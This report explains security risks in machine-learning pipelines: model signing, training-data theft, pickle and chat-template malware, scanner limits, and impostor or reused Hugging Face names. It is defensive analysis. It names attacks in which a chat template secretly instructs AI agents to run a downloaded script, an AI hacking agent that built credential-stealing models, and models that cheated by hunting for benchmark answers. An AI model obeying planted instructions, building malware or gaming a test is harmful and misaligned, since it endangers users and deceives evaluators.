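# Unsigned models and stolen training data as security risks in machine learning pipelines

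## What a training pipeline handles, and what signing and exfiltration mean

A machine learning pipeline is the steps an organisation takes to collect data, train a model on it and run that model for users. Two security failures recur in these pipelines. Organisations deploy models without checking who made them or whether anyone has altered them since, and training data leaves the environment meant to hold it.

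Organisations seldom build a model from nothing, because training a large model costs much more than adapting one. A company will often download a general-purpose model from a public hub and continue training it on its own data. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The company's pipeline therefore starts with files made by someone it doesn't know, and it handles data that outsiders would like to have.

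### One model, from raw data to users

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides the pipeline into 19 stages, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides it into 32. Six are enough to show who can access or change each part of the pipeline.

Tarnbrook Mutual, a fictional insurer, wants a model to read claim letters and draft a decision for a human adjuster. It exports 400,000 old claims from its case system, with the letters, medical reports and decisions, and pays an outside firm to label the reason for each decision. This is the raw data. Tarnbrook's data engineers remove duplicates and broken records and put the result in cloud storage. They also set aside 2,000 claims, with the correct decisions, to test the model.

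A training job on rented machines loads the stored dataset and an open model from Hugging Face, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Every few hours the job saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase days of work. The team tests the last checkpoint on the 2,000 test claims. If the score is satisfactory, they upload the model to the registry, the company's store of approved models. Serving machines download it from there and run it whenever an adjuster opens a claim.

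| Step | Who can read | Who can write |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Claims staff, the labelling firm | Claims staff, the labelling firm, and customers, whose letters become data |
| Storage | Data engineers, cloud administrators, training jobs | Data engineers, cloud administrators, cleaning scripts |
| Training | Machine learning engineers, and every software library that the training code loads | Anyone who can change the training code, one of its libraries or the downloaded model |
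| Checkpoint | Machine learning engineers | The training job, machine learning engineers |
| Registry | Every team that deploys models | Release engineers, and anyone else who holds an upload token |
| Serving | The serving machines (adjusters see only the model's answers) | Platform engineers, who choose which version runs |

The right-hand column is probably longer than a Tarnbrook manager would expect. It includes customers. It also includes the volunteers who maintain the libraries, because a library runs with the same permissions as the code that loads it. And if Tarnbrook trains next year's model on the adjusters' corrections, anyone who can feed bad corrections into the running system can write to the dataset. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* treats this feedback loop as a security problem for the same reason.

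Stealing from a pipeline step takes read access and tampering with it takes write access, so an intruder may be able to do one without the other. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder reached a limited set of the company's internal datasets in July 2026, and the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

### The supply-chain argument

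A model can also be tampered with before Tarnbrook downloads it. In *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that open models have a supply-chain problem much like that of open-source software, and that attackers have already exploited parts of it. In their comparison, training code corresponds to a program's source code, training data to some of the outside components the program depends on, the training run to the build that turns source code into a working program, and the finished model to the package that users install.

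They name three kinds of risk:

- An attacker replaces a model with something malicious, such as malware.
- A developer trains a model with a vulnerable version of a framework, the software that does the training.
- A developer trains a model on restricted data, or on poisoned data, which someone has altered so that the model behaves as they want.

Tarnbrook inherits all three from whoever made its base model, then runs them again itself. In the slides for their talk, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn and colleagues mark eight points where an attacker can get in. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the training code, break into the place that stores the code, or have the developer train from a modified copy. They can also compromise a dependency or the training run itself. Once the model exists, they can upload a modified version, take over the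 hub, or lead a user to a compromised model. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that researchers had explored poisoned training data extensively, and that the paper adds attacks on a much wider surface.

Meiklejohn and colleagues respond to the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast to build defences now, and that the defences would add too much overhead. On urgency, they point to attacks that have already happened, including malware on Hugging Face. They propose that the hubs adopt the defences first, so that the training frameworks can stay as they are while the tools are changing. They also measured the time taken by hashing, the slowest part of signing a model. Hashing a one-terabyte file took about 19% of the time needed to save it, which seems acceptable.

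A user who distrusts an open-source package can read its code, but nobody can check a model by reading its billions of weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) gives this opacity as a reason why users struggle to detect a compromised model. They therefore depend more on knowing where the model came from.

### Signing the model

Meiklejohn and colleagues want publishers to sign their models. Tarnbrook's finished model, for example, is a folder containing the weights in several large files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers the model works on) and a template that wraps each claim letter in standing instructions. Together these files are the model artifact. If someone with a stolen upload token replaces one of the weights files in the registry, the serving machines will load it the next morning, and nobody will know without some kind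 of check.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Tarnbrook could record the hash of every file on the day training ends and check the files against those hashes later. But an attacker who can replace a file in the registry can probably also replace a list of hashes stored next to it.

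A digital signature closes that gap. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer uses a private key, which nobody else holds, to compute a value from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. An attacker who swaps the file cannot make a valid signature for the new one.

If each file were signed separately, someone could combine last year's configuration with this year's weights and every signature would still pass. To prevent this, the signer creates and signs a manifest, which the documentation of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, defines as "a listing of hashes for every object in the model". For files f₁ to fₙ and a hash function H, the manifest lists H(f₁) to H(fₙ). The model passes only if the manifest's signature is valid and every hash recomputed from the files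 on disk matches the listed one.

The manifest needs to cover the whole folder. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), organisations commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and treat templates and settings as freely editable afterwards. At Tarnbrook, one extra line in the template could instruct the model to approve every claim from a certain garage, while the weights stayed the same and their signature remained valid. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has listed this kind of change since July 2026. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack used in the *Conjunctive Poisoning* experiments, but publishers on open hubs rarely do it.

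Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't show who signed a model. Tarnbrook's servers also need to check the signer identity, meaning the person, organisation or automated process responsible for the signature. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, instructs users of the company's Granite models to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. Tarnbrook might set its servers to accept only models signed by its automated release job.

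Provenance is the record of where a model came from and what people did to it. Tarnbrook's would name the base model and the versions of the dataset and training code. Such a record is just a text file until somebody vouches for it. A signed statement about an artifact is called an attestation, and the Coalition for Secure AI sorts attestations by what the signer claims. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim describes the model itself, for example that it got 91% of the 2,000 test claims right. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. If a signer turns out to have lied, the coalition's remedy is for users to trust that signer less from then on.

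The coalition wants producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Tarnbrook should therefore sign the checkpoint as soon as the training job writes it, and the serving machines should verify the signature just before loading the model. That last check is easy to leave out. NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing the check when a serving system downloads a model still had to be done manually.

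Datasets can be signed too. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with US and foreign partners, recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who changes it sign the revision. At Tarnbrook, the engineer who deletes the duplicates would sign the shorter dataset.

### Unchanged, genuine and safe

Integrity means that the model is unchanged: the files on the serving machine are the ones Tarnbrook signed. Authenticity means that it comes from the claimed source. Safety means that it behaves well, which for Tarnbrook includes not refusing valid claims and not containing a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present). A valid signature from the expected signer establishes integrity and authenticity, but not safety. If someone had slipped a few hundred doctored letters into the raw data, Tarnbrook would have unknowingly trained on them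 and signed the resulting model, and every check would have passed.

The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, since those depend on the training process and the data. It is less careful about hubs, where it describes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated". That is true only for users who verify the signature and know which signer and version to expect. A compromised hub could still give a user who does not check the version an old, validly signed release with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed.

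Signatures also don't keep files secret. According to NIST's *digital signature* glossary entry, they protect authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot later deny having signed), "but not confidentiality". Even if Tarnbrook signed every file it owns, a thief could still copy them all.

### How training data gets out, and why anyone wants it

Dataset exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of training data out of the environment meant to hold it. The eight points that Meiklejohn and colleagues mark are all places where something harmful can enter the pipeline, so theft needs separate treatment. Training data can leave by three routes.

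A thief can copy the stored files. MITRE lists this as exfiltration by traditional cyber means. At Tarnbrook, the thief would need a stolen password for the storage account or access to the training job, which has to be able to read the whole dataset.

A thief can take the data from a supplier. The labelling firm has its own copy of Tarnbrook's claims, which Tarnbrook's defences do not protect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

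A trained model may memorise parts of its training data, which an attacker can sometimes recover with well-chosen queries.

Personal data, such as Tarnbrook's medical reports, is the obvious target for a thief, but datasets also contain things that nobody meant to include. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Truffle Security of every public dataset on Hugging Face. The scan found 221,303 working credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 6,003 datasets. Those datasets were public, so no one had to steal them, but private datasets may well contain credentials too, and a thief who finds a working one can use it to get into other systems.

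Attackers may also want trade secrets. Tarnbrook's labels record how its adjusters actually decide, which a competitor would pay to know. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta indefinitely paused its work with Mercor after the breach there, because the attackers may have learned how Meta and other clients train their models. Stolen material can also bear on a legal dispute. Mediasat's *Утечка данных Suno раскрыла, откуда ИИ-генератор брал музыку для обучения* (2026) reports that a hacker gave the news site 404 Media an archive from Suno, which makes a music generator. The archive held source code and collection instructions, and according to one file Suno had processed more than two million audio clips from YouTube Music. The US record industry's association had already accused Suno of training on copyrighted work. Suno maintains that it used music files openly available on the internet.

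Benchmark answers are worth stealing because they make a weak model look strong. A vendor with a copy of Tarnbrook's 2,000 test claims could tune a product to get every one right, and Tarnbrook would buy it because of its score. A model being tested may also look for the answers itself, and OpenAI has described models that did so in order to cheat.

Tarnbrook can partly recover from tampering by deleting the altered model and restoring the last version whose signature checks out, although it cannot undo decisions that the bad model has already influenced. Theft leaves the original in place, so there is nothing to restore and often no missing file to reveal the theft. Unlike a leaked password, customers' medical histories cannot be changed after a leak. Containing the intrusion does not help with copies that have already left. According to Mediasat, Suno learned of its breach in November 2025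 and says that it contained the breach quickly and that the leak affected mostly outdated code, but the archive still reached the press the following July.

Paying does not solve this either. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, a group calling itself TeamPCP stole source code from the French AI company Mistral, including code that the group said was used for training and benchmarking. The group asked for up to $25,000 and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. It invited Mistral to bid and promised that only one buyer would get the files, but Mistral would have had no way to check that promise.

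## Model files that run hidden code

An attacker can steal Tarnbrook's claims by publishing a model and waiting for Tarnbrook to load it. Any program hidden in the model runs with the training job's permissions, so it can read every claim. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but the folder that Tarnbrook downloads can also hold code. This code can be in the weights file, in Python scripts that the publisher added, or in the chat template, which wraps each message.

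### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in tool for saving objects to a file and restoring them later. Because Python objects can be complicated, a pickle file stores a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and the computer that loads the file carries out those instructions in order. Most of the instructions do simple things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But an instruction can also import a function from any library on the machine, and another can call that function with arguments stored in the file. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild the model's layers. An attacker can use them to import a function that runs system commands, and then to run one. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has used it.

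Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a company that bans pickle will lose some reputable models. A file's extension does not reliably show whether it needs pickle. Among 1,266 files that had a suspicious extension but no scan result from Hugging Face, 685 needed pickle and 580 did not.

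Attackers do use the format. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 models that users uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, nearly all in pickle or in formats that can contain it. One was disguised as a version of Qwen, a well-known open model, but its weights file was 10 kilobytes instead of the expected size of about 300 megabytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's machine. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. Another model collected details of the machine and sent them to outside servers. Ali and Case count only these two of the 41 as real-world malware.

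From version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used training framework, opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader, which blocks the import of any function outside a fixed list. Restricted loaders can also block harmless models. PickleBall, one that researchers built for models, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. An engineer whose model won't load will be tempted to switch the restriction off. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got past PyTorch's restricted loader and several scanners, so the loader is worth having but isn't a complete defence.

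### What safetensors removes

Safetensors is a file format that stores a model's weights as plain data, with a description of how to arrange them. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the file contains nothing for a computer to run. An attacker also can't attach a program to the end of the file, because the format doesn't allow extra data there, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

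If Tarnbrook accepted only safetensors files, it would avoid the risk of hidden code in pickle files. But safetensors covers only the weights, so the chat template, settings and any scripts in the folder could still be dangerous. The weights themselves could also contain a backdoor, which no file format can rule out.

### Repositories that bring their own code

Hugging Face's libraries contain the code for well-known model designs. For a new design, the publisher puts Python files in the repository and names them in the configuration file. Loading the model then requires running the publisher's code. By default the libraries stop with an error, and the user has to set an option called trust_remote_code to continue. The option only protects users who read the code before they agree to run it, and many probably don't.

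In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing models that exploited this. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account uploaded what looked like a tuned version of Meta's open model Llama 3.2, but the repository contained a program for stealing credentials. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run before any weights were loaded. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template contained code meant to escape the restricted environment in which it runs.

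Once running, the program copied the environment variables, settings where server software often keeps passwords and keys. It also copied the token that identifies a machine to the rest of its cluster. It uploaded all of this to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. This was a clever destination because a company that downloads models has to let its servers contact Hugging Face anyway.

The agent tested the model on its own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program stole the agent's secrets, including its API key and a database password, and posted them. JFrog learned from the leak that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

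Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, presumably because a pickle scanner had nothing to scan. This version looked for the folders and databases of a model-serving platform, so it targeted serving machines like Tarnbrook's. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

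Up-to-date software with default settings would have blocked the attack. PyTorch's restricted loader stops the pickle files, Hugging Face's transformers library runs templates in a sandbox, and the Python files need the user's permission to run. The attack's speed should still worry defenders. The agent went from a botched first attempt to a model that drew no warning in five hours, and it could repeat the process under another name for very little money.

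#### When the check and the load disagree

In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, a repository could run code on a user's machine without permission even when trust_remote_code was off, which should have prevented it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report for the security company Zafran, describes several ways this could happen.

Diffusers checked for custom code while it was downloading the model. If it found some and the user hadn't agreed to it, it stopped. Otherwise it finished the download, and then worked out all over again, from the files on disk, which code to run. Nothing compared the two results, so an attacker only had to make the load find code that the check had missed. Zaban and Shani list these ways of doing it:

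- The check and the load used different rules for recognising custom code, so a script with a particular name passed the check and ran anyway. The model could still work normally afterwards, and the user would notice nothing.
- The check read a configuration file from the hub, and Diffusers fetched the remaining files in a separate request. In local tests an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository in between. That is hopeless against one chosen victim. But the owner of a popular repository could switch the files back and forth and catch a share of the people downloading it.
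- A user could combine a model from one repository with loading code from another, and the check covered only the model's repository.
- When a user loaded a model from a local folder, the check never ran.

Zafran reported the first two to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026, and another researcher reported the rest. Hugging Face fixed them by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. The fix came in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April according to Zafran's timeline. Anyone running an older version is still exposed, and Diffusers is widely used, with 8.1 million downloads in July 2026 according to The Hacker News. The Hacker News also reported the maintainers' advice for people who can't upgrade, which includes searching a downloaded folder for unexpected Python files before loading it.

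Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in the transformers library. After a user reads and approves a publisher's code, the library in some cases fetches the code again before running it. If the publisher has changed the code since the user approved it, the library prints a warning and runs the new version. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

Tarnbrook can avoid this kind of swap by requesting one exact version of a repository, so that every request returns the same files. A signature check would also catch the swap, but neither measure helps if the publisher's original code was malicious.

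### Chat templates in GGUF files

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into a single file. Developers usually release the full-size model, and volunteers compress it and publish the GGUF versions, so users often download from someone the developer has never heard of. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

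GGUF stores weights as plain data, as safetensors does, but the chat template in a GGUF file is a small program that runs every time the user sends a message. It can check the message for a certain phrase and, if the phrase is there, give the model an extra instruction. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run commands on the host computer. Running templates in a sandbox fixes that, but it doesn't stop a template from adding a harmful instruction, because templates are meant to add text.

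Fogel and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction by altering the templates of 18 models and leaving the weights alone. When a chosen phrase appeared in the question, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, accuracy didn't measurably change, so a company running ordinary tests would find nothing wrong. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. Reading the template on the repository's web page may not help either. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes how an attacker can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one.

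#### The malspark scan

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark, a security research group, searched for such files across all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The group read 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious GGUF repositories, which belonged to two accounts. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day.

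One account uploaded two models with a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model software never reads. The templates were harmless at first, but four days after opening its repositories, the account replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, unpacked and started the hidden program. The program steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and takes webcam pictures, and it mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

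The other account's three models contained no hidden program. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. malspark could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Loading any of the five did no harm by itself. The attacks needed a person to paste an unexplained command, or an agent with permission to run one. The "more than 2,400 victims" in malspark's headline is therefore an overstatement. Anyone who downloaded from the first account before the template changed got the hidden program without the command that starts it, and nobody knows how many of the others pasted the command. 黃 reports that the download count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November.

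Five bad repositories out of the roughly 180,000 that Fogel and colleagues counted in April comes to 0.003%. The number of GGUF repositories has probably grown since then, which would put the rate nearer 0.002%, or about one in 50,000. That is reassuring for someone who picks a GGUF model at random, as far as it goes. There are several reasons to think the true rate is higher:

- The scan describes a single day. If malspark had read the templates two days earlier, it would have found nothing wrong with those of the first account.
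- It covered public repositories on one hub. The second account also had a copy of its model on Ollama, another source of models for home use.
- A scanner can recognise a command that downloads a script. It will have more trouble with a polite sentence telling a coding assistant to prefer a certain library, which could be an attack or a matter of taste.
- Reading the template reveals nothing about a backdoor in the weights.

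The count also depends on how the researcher defines malicious. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, roughly five times malspark's rate. It counts any template that secretly changes a model's answers, whether or not it infects a computer. The source is weak, but its broader definition seems right for Tarnbrook, since the template that favours one garage would never infect anything.

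The malspark rate also does not apply to pickle, because malspark examined templates and data hidden after the weights. Ali and Case found 41 models among 105,000 new uploads, or 0.04%, more than ten times the malspark rate.

### How much a scanner catches

Hugging Face scans the models on its site, and a company can run the same kind of tool before loading a model. The usual scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they import against a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, Fickling has a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both.

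Neither kind of list works very well, because legitimate models and attacks can use the same functions. Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, appears in both attacks and ordinary image-recognition models, so a scanner that forbids it raises false alarms and one that permits it may miss an attack. Nobody has managed to list all the Python functions that can run code, either, because there are so many.

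The best recent measurement of how many malicious models scanners miss comes from Ali and Case, who ran four scanners on their 41 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. The weakest scanner caught 29% of the malicious models and the strongest caught 93%. *Beyond F1*, an eBay study by Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), examined how often a scanner reaches any verdict. They built 135 kinds of artificial test file whose correct labels they knew.

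| Scanner | Malicious models caught, of 41 in Ali and Case | Harmless models flagged, of 252 in Ali and Case | Verdicts reached, of 135 in Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 | 67 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 | Not tested |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 | 110 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 | 135 |

The figures for caught models are probably too high, because the 41 include only models that Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, had found. Unlike the other tools, ModelShield loads and runs each model in isolation and monitors which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models, and its median time of 12 seconds per model is fast enough for a hub to use. But it can only detect what happens during that run, so it misses a program that waits for a certain date or needs Windows.

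Ali and Case tested this by running the four ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, and a manual inspection found that eight of those were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Nobody therefore knows how many malicious models go undetected by every tool.

The last column of the table matters because ModelScan failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious kinds of file in the eBay tests, although every verdict it reached was correct. A pipeline that lets a model through unless the scanner flags it would have accepted all 48. Something similar has happened on Hugging Face. In February 2025, Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) described two models that opened reverse shells. PickleScan had reported an error when it reached a broken part of the file but had not reported the dangerous function, which would already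 have run. The models apparently stayed online for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed them and improved the scanner.

Scanners also raise many false alarms. Of the 565 flags in Ali and Case's test, 557 were wrong, or about 70 for each real attack. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious in any of them. False alarms make the largest published count hard to interpret. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. Most of the flagged models are likely to be harmless ones with an unusual import.

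Qin and colleagues try to reduce the false alarms with a language model. Their scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses the language model to check whether the way each function is used makes sense for loading weights. On their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones. The result depends heavily on the choice of language model. With a different one, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood the one simple attempt its developers describe, but they accept that a more careful attack might succeed.

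A scanner's warning is therefore more useful to Tarnbrook than a clean result. The insurer adopts only a handful of models a year, so an engineer can investigate every warning, and the company can reject any file that the scanner fails to finish checking. A hub with millions of models can't do either. Even when the scanner finds nothing, Tarnbrook should refuse pickle wherever a safetensors version exists, leave custom code switched off, and replace the template in the file with one that its own staff have read. It should also first load each new model on a machine that holds no claims or passwords and can't upload anything, even to Hugging Face.

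## Impostor models and reused account names

Tarnbrook's precautions against hidden code begin only after it has chosen a model. An attacker may find it easier to influence that choice, either by copying a model that people want or by taking over an account name that their software already uses.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks names, addresses, account numbers and other personal details in text. According to OpenAI's announcement, a company can run it on its own machines, so the unmasked text doesn't have to leave the company. Tarnbrook could use it to remove customers' names from its 400,000 claims before training.

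OpenAI published the model on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model on the hub) almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Their only change was to add an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

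The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. A function whose name suggested an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without the user seeing it. On Windows, this installed an infostealer, a program that collects credentials and sends them to an attacker. It took passwords and session cookies saved in browsers, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of programs for logging in to servers. On macOS and Linux, the command failed silently.

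A session cookie shows a website that the user has already logged in, so a thief who has one can often skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. If a Tarnbrook engineer had run the script on a Windows laptop that was logged in to the company's cloud storage, the attackers could probably have read the claims. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it, and to replace every credential stored there.

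Most defences against code that runs when a model loads would not have helped, because the users started the script themselves. Safetensors, PyTorch's restricted loader and the trust_remote_code setting protect users when a library loads a model.

#### What the download count measured

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The names of the accounts that liked it are strong evidence that the likes were inflated. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern.

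The downloads are harder to judge, but they would have been easy to fake. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files, usually the configuration file, even if the request doesn't download the file. One person with a short program could therefore produce thousands of downloads. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless reported that the infostealer had gone to "more than 240,000 computers". Nobody has published the number of victims, which is probably far smaller, since only Windows users who ran the script could be infected.

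Download totals are only approximate even when no one has manipulated them. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who recorded the figures daily showed that the all-time count for one Qwen model fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. A reply said that Hugging Face knew of the problem and was working on it.

#### The related repositories

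HiddenLayer also found six repositories under an account called anthfu. Their names borrowed from well-known models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude, and they contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu. The attackers uploaded all six on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's report. The repositories may have lasted longer because they never reached the top of a list.

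One of the attackers' servers had also distributed a program that HiddenLayer says may be linked to an earlier campaign on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

Earlier impostors had used the same approach. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* describes a Hugging Face organisation called "facebook-llama", whose models ran hidden code. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's work on AI, said that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models. He said that one is Meta's and that security researchers run the others to show that a familiar name isn't enough to trust a model.

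### When a name changes hands

The fake Privacy Filter worked only on people who picked the wrong repository. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes how a company can pick the right repository and still receive an attacker's files.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. Suppose Tarnbrook's training script fetches its base model as wexcombe/base-7b, from a fictional company called Wexcombe. If Wexcombe deletes its account, Hugging Face makes the name available again. A stranger can then register it, create a model called base-7b and upload any files they like. The next time Tarnbrook's script runs, it downloads the stranger's model, even if nobody at Tarnbrook has changed anything.

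In this version Tarnbrook gets some warning, because the model doesn't exist between the deletion and the stranger's upload. The script fails during that gap, and an engineer will probably look into it. There may be no such warning if Wexcombe transferred the model to another account before deleting its own account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the script keeps working and nobody has a reason to edit it. But if a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there, the stranger's copy takes priority over the redirect. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this attack is less likely to raise suspicion because there is no interruption.

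#### The demonstrations

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models that Google still listed as verified even though their authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under the old title. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

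Saraf and Balassiano did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. An attacker could use these permissions to gain initial access to a customer's cloud account. They removed the malicious code from both models afterwards. Their report shows that the attack works but gives no evidence that criminals were using it, since all the takeovers it describes were their own.

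Unit 42 also found models on Kaggle, Google's data science site, that were open to the same attack. Kaggle offers thousands of models that come from Hugging Face. A customer of such a service can receive an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face. On GitHub, the team found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that refer to models whose names a stranger could register. These references are easy to miss, because they can be in default settings, comments, documentation and example notebooks as well as in the main code.

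#### What the providers changed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors no longer exist and marks them as "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. This fixes most of the problem, but a daily scan for missing authors might miss a name that someone else registers within hours of its deletion.

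The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a change only at Google, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

Hugging Face could retire the old names of popular models, much as the software host GitHub already does for popular projects. GitHub's *Renaming an organization* explains that when an organisation changes its name, the old name becomes available, and its new owner can override the redirects. But if people copied a public project more than 100 times in the week before the change, GitHub permanently retires that combination of owner and project name. This lets GitHub free up account names while protecting references to the most widely used projects, but not to less popular ones.

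It is less clear what happens when an organisation renames its Hugging Face account instead of deleting it. A user in the forum thread *How to change your username* searched for the rules in 2026 and found no public documentation on whether the site reserves the old name or redirects from it. A company that depends on a renamed publisher should therefore update its scripts to use the new name.

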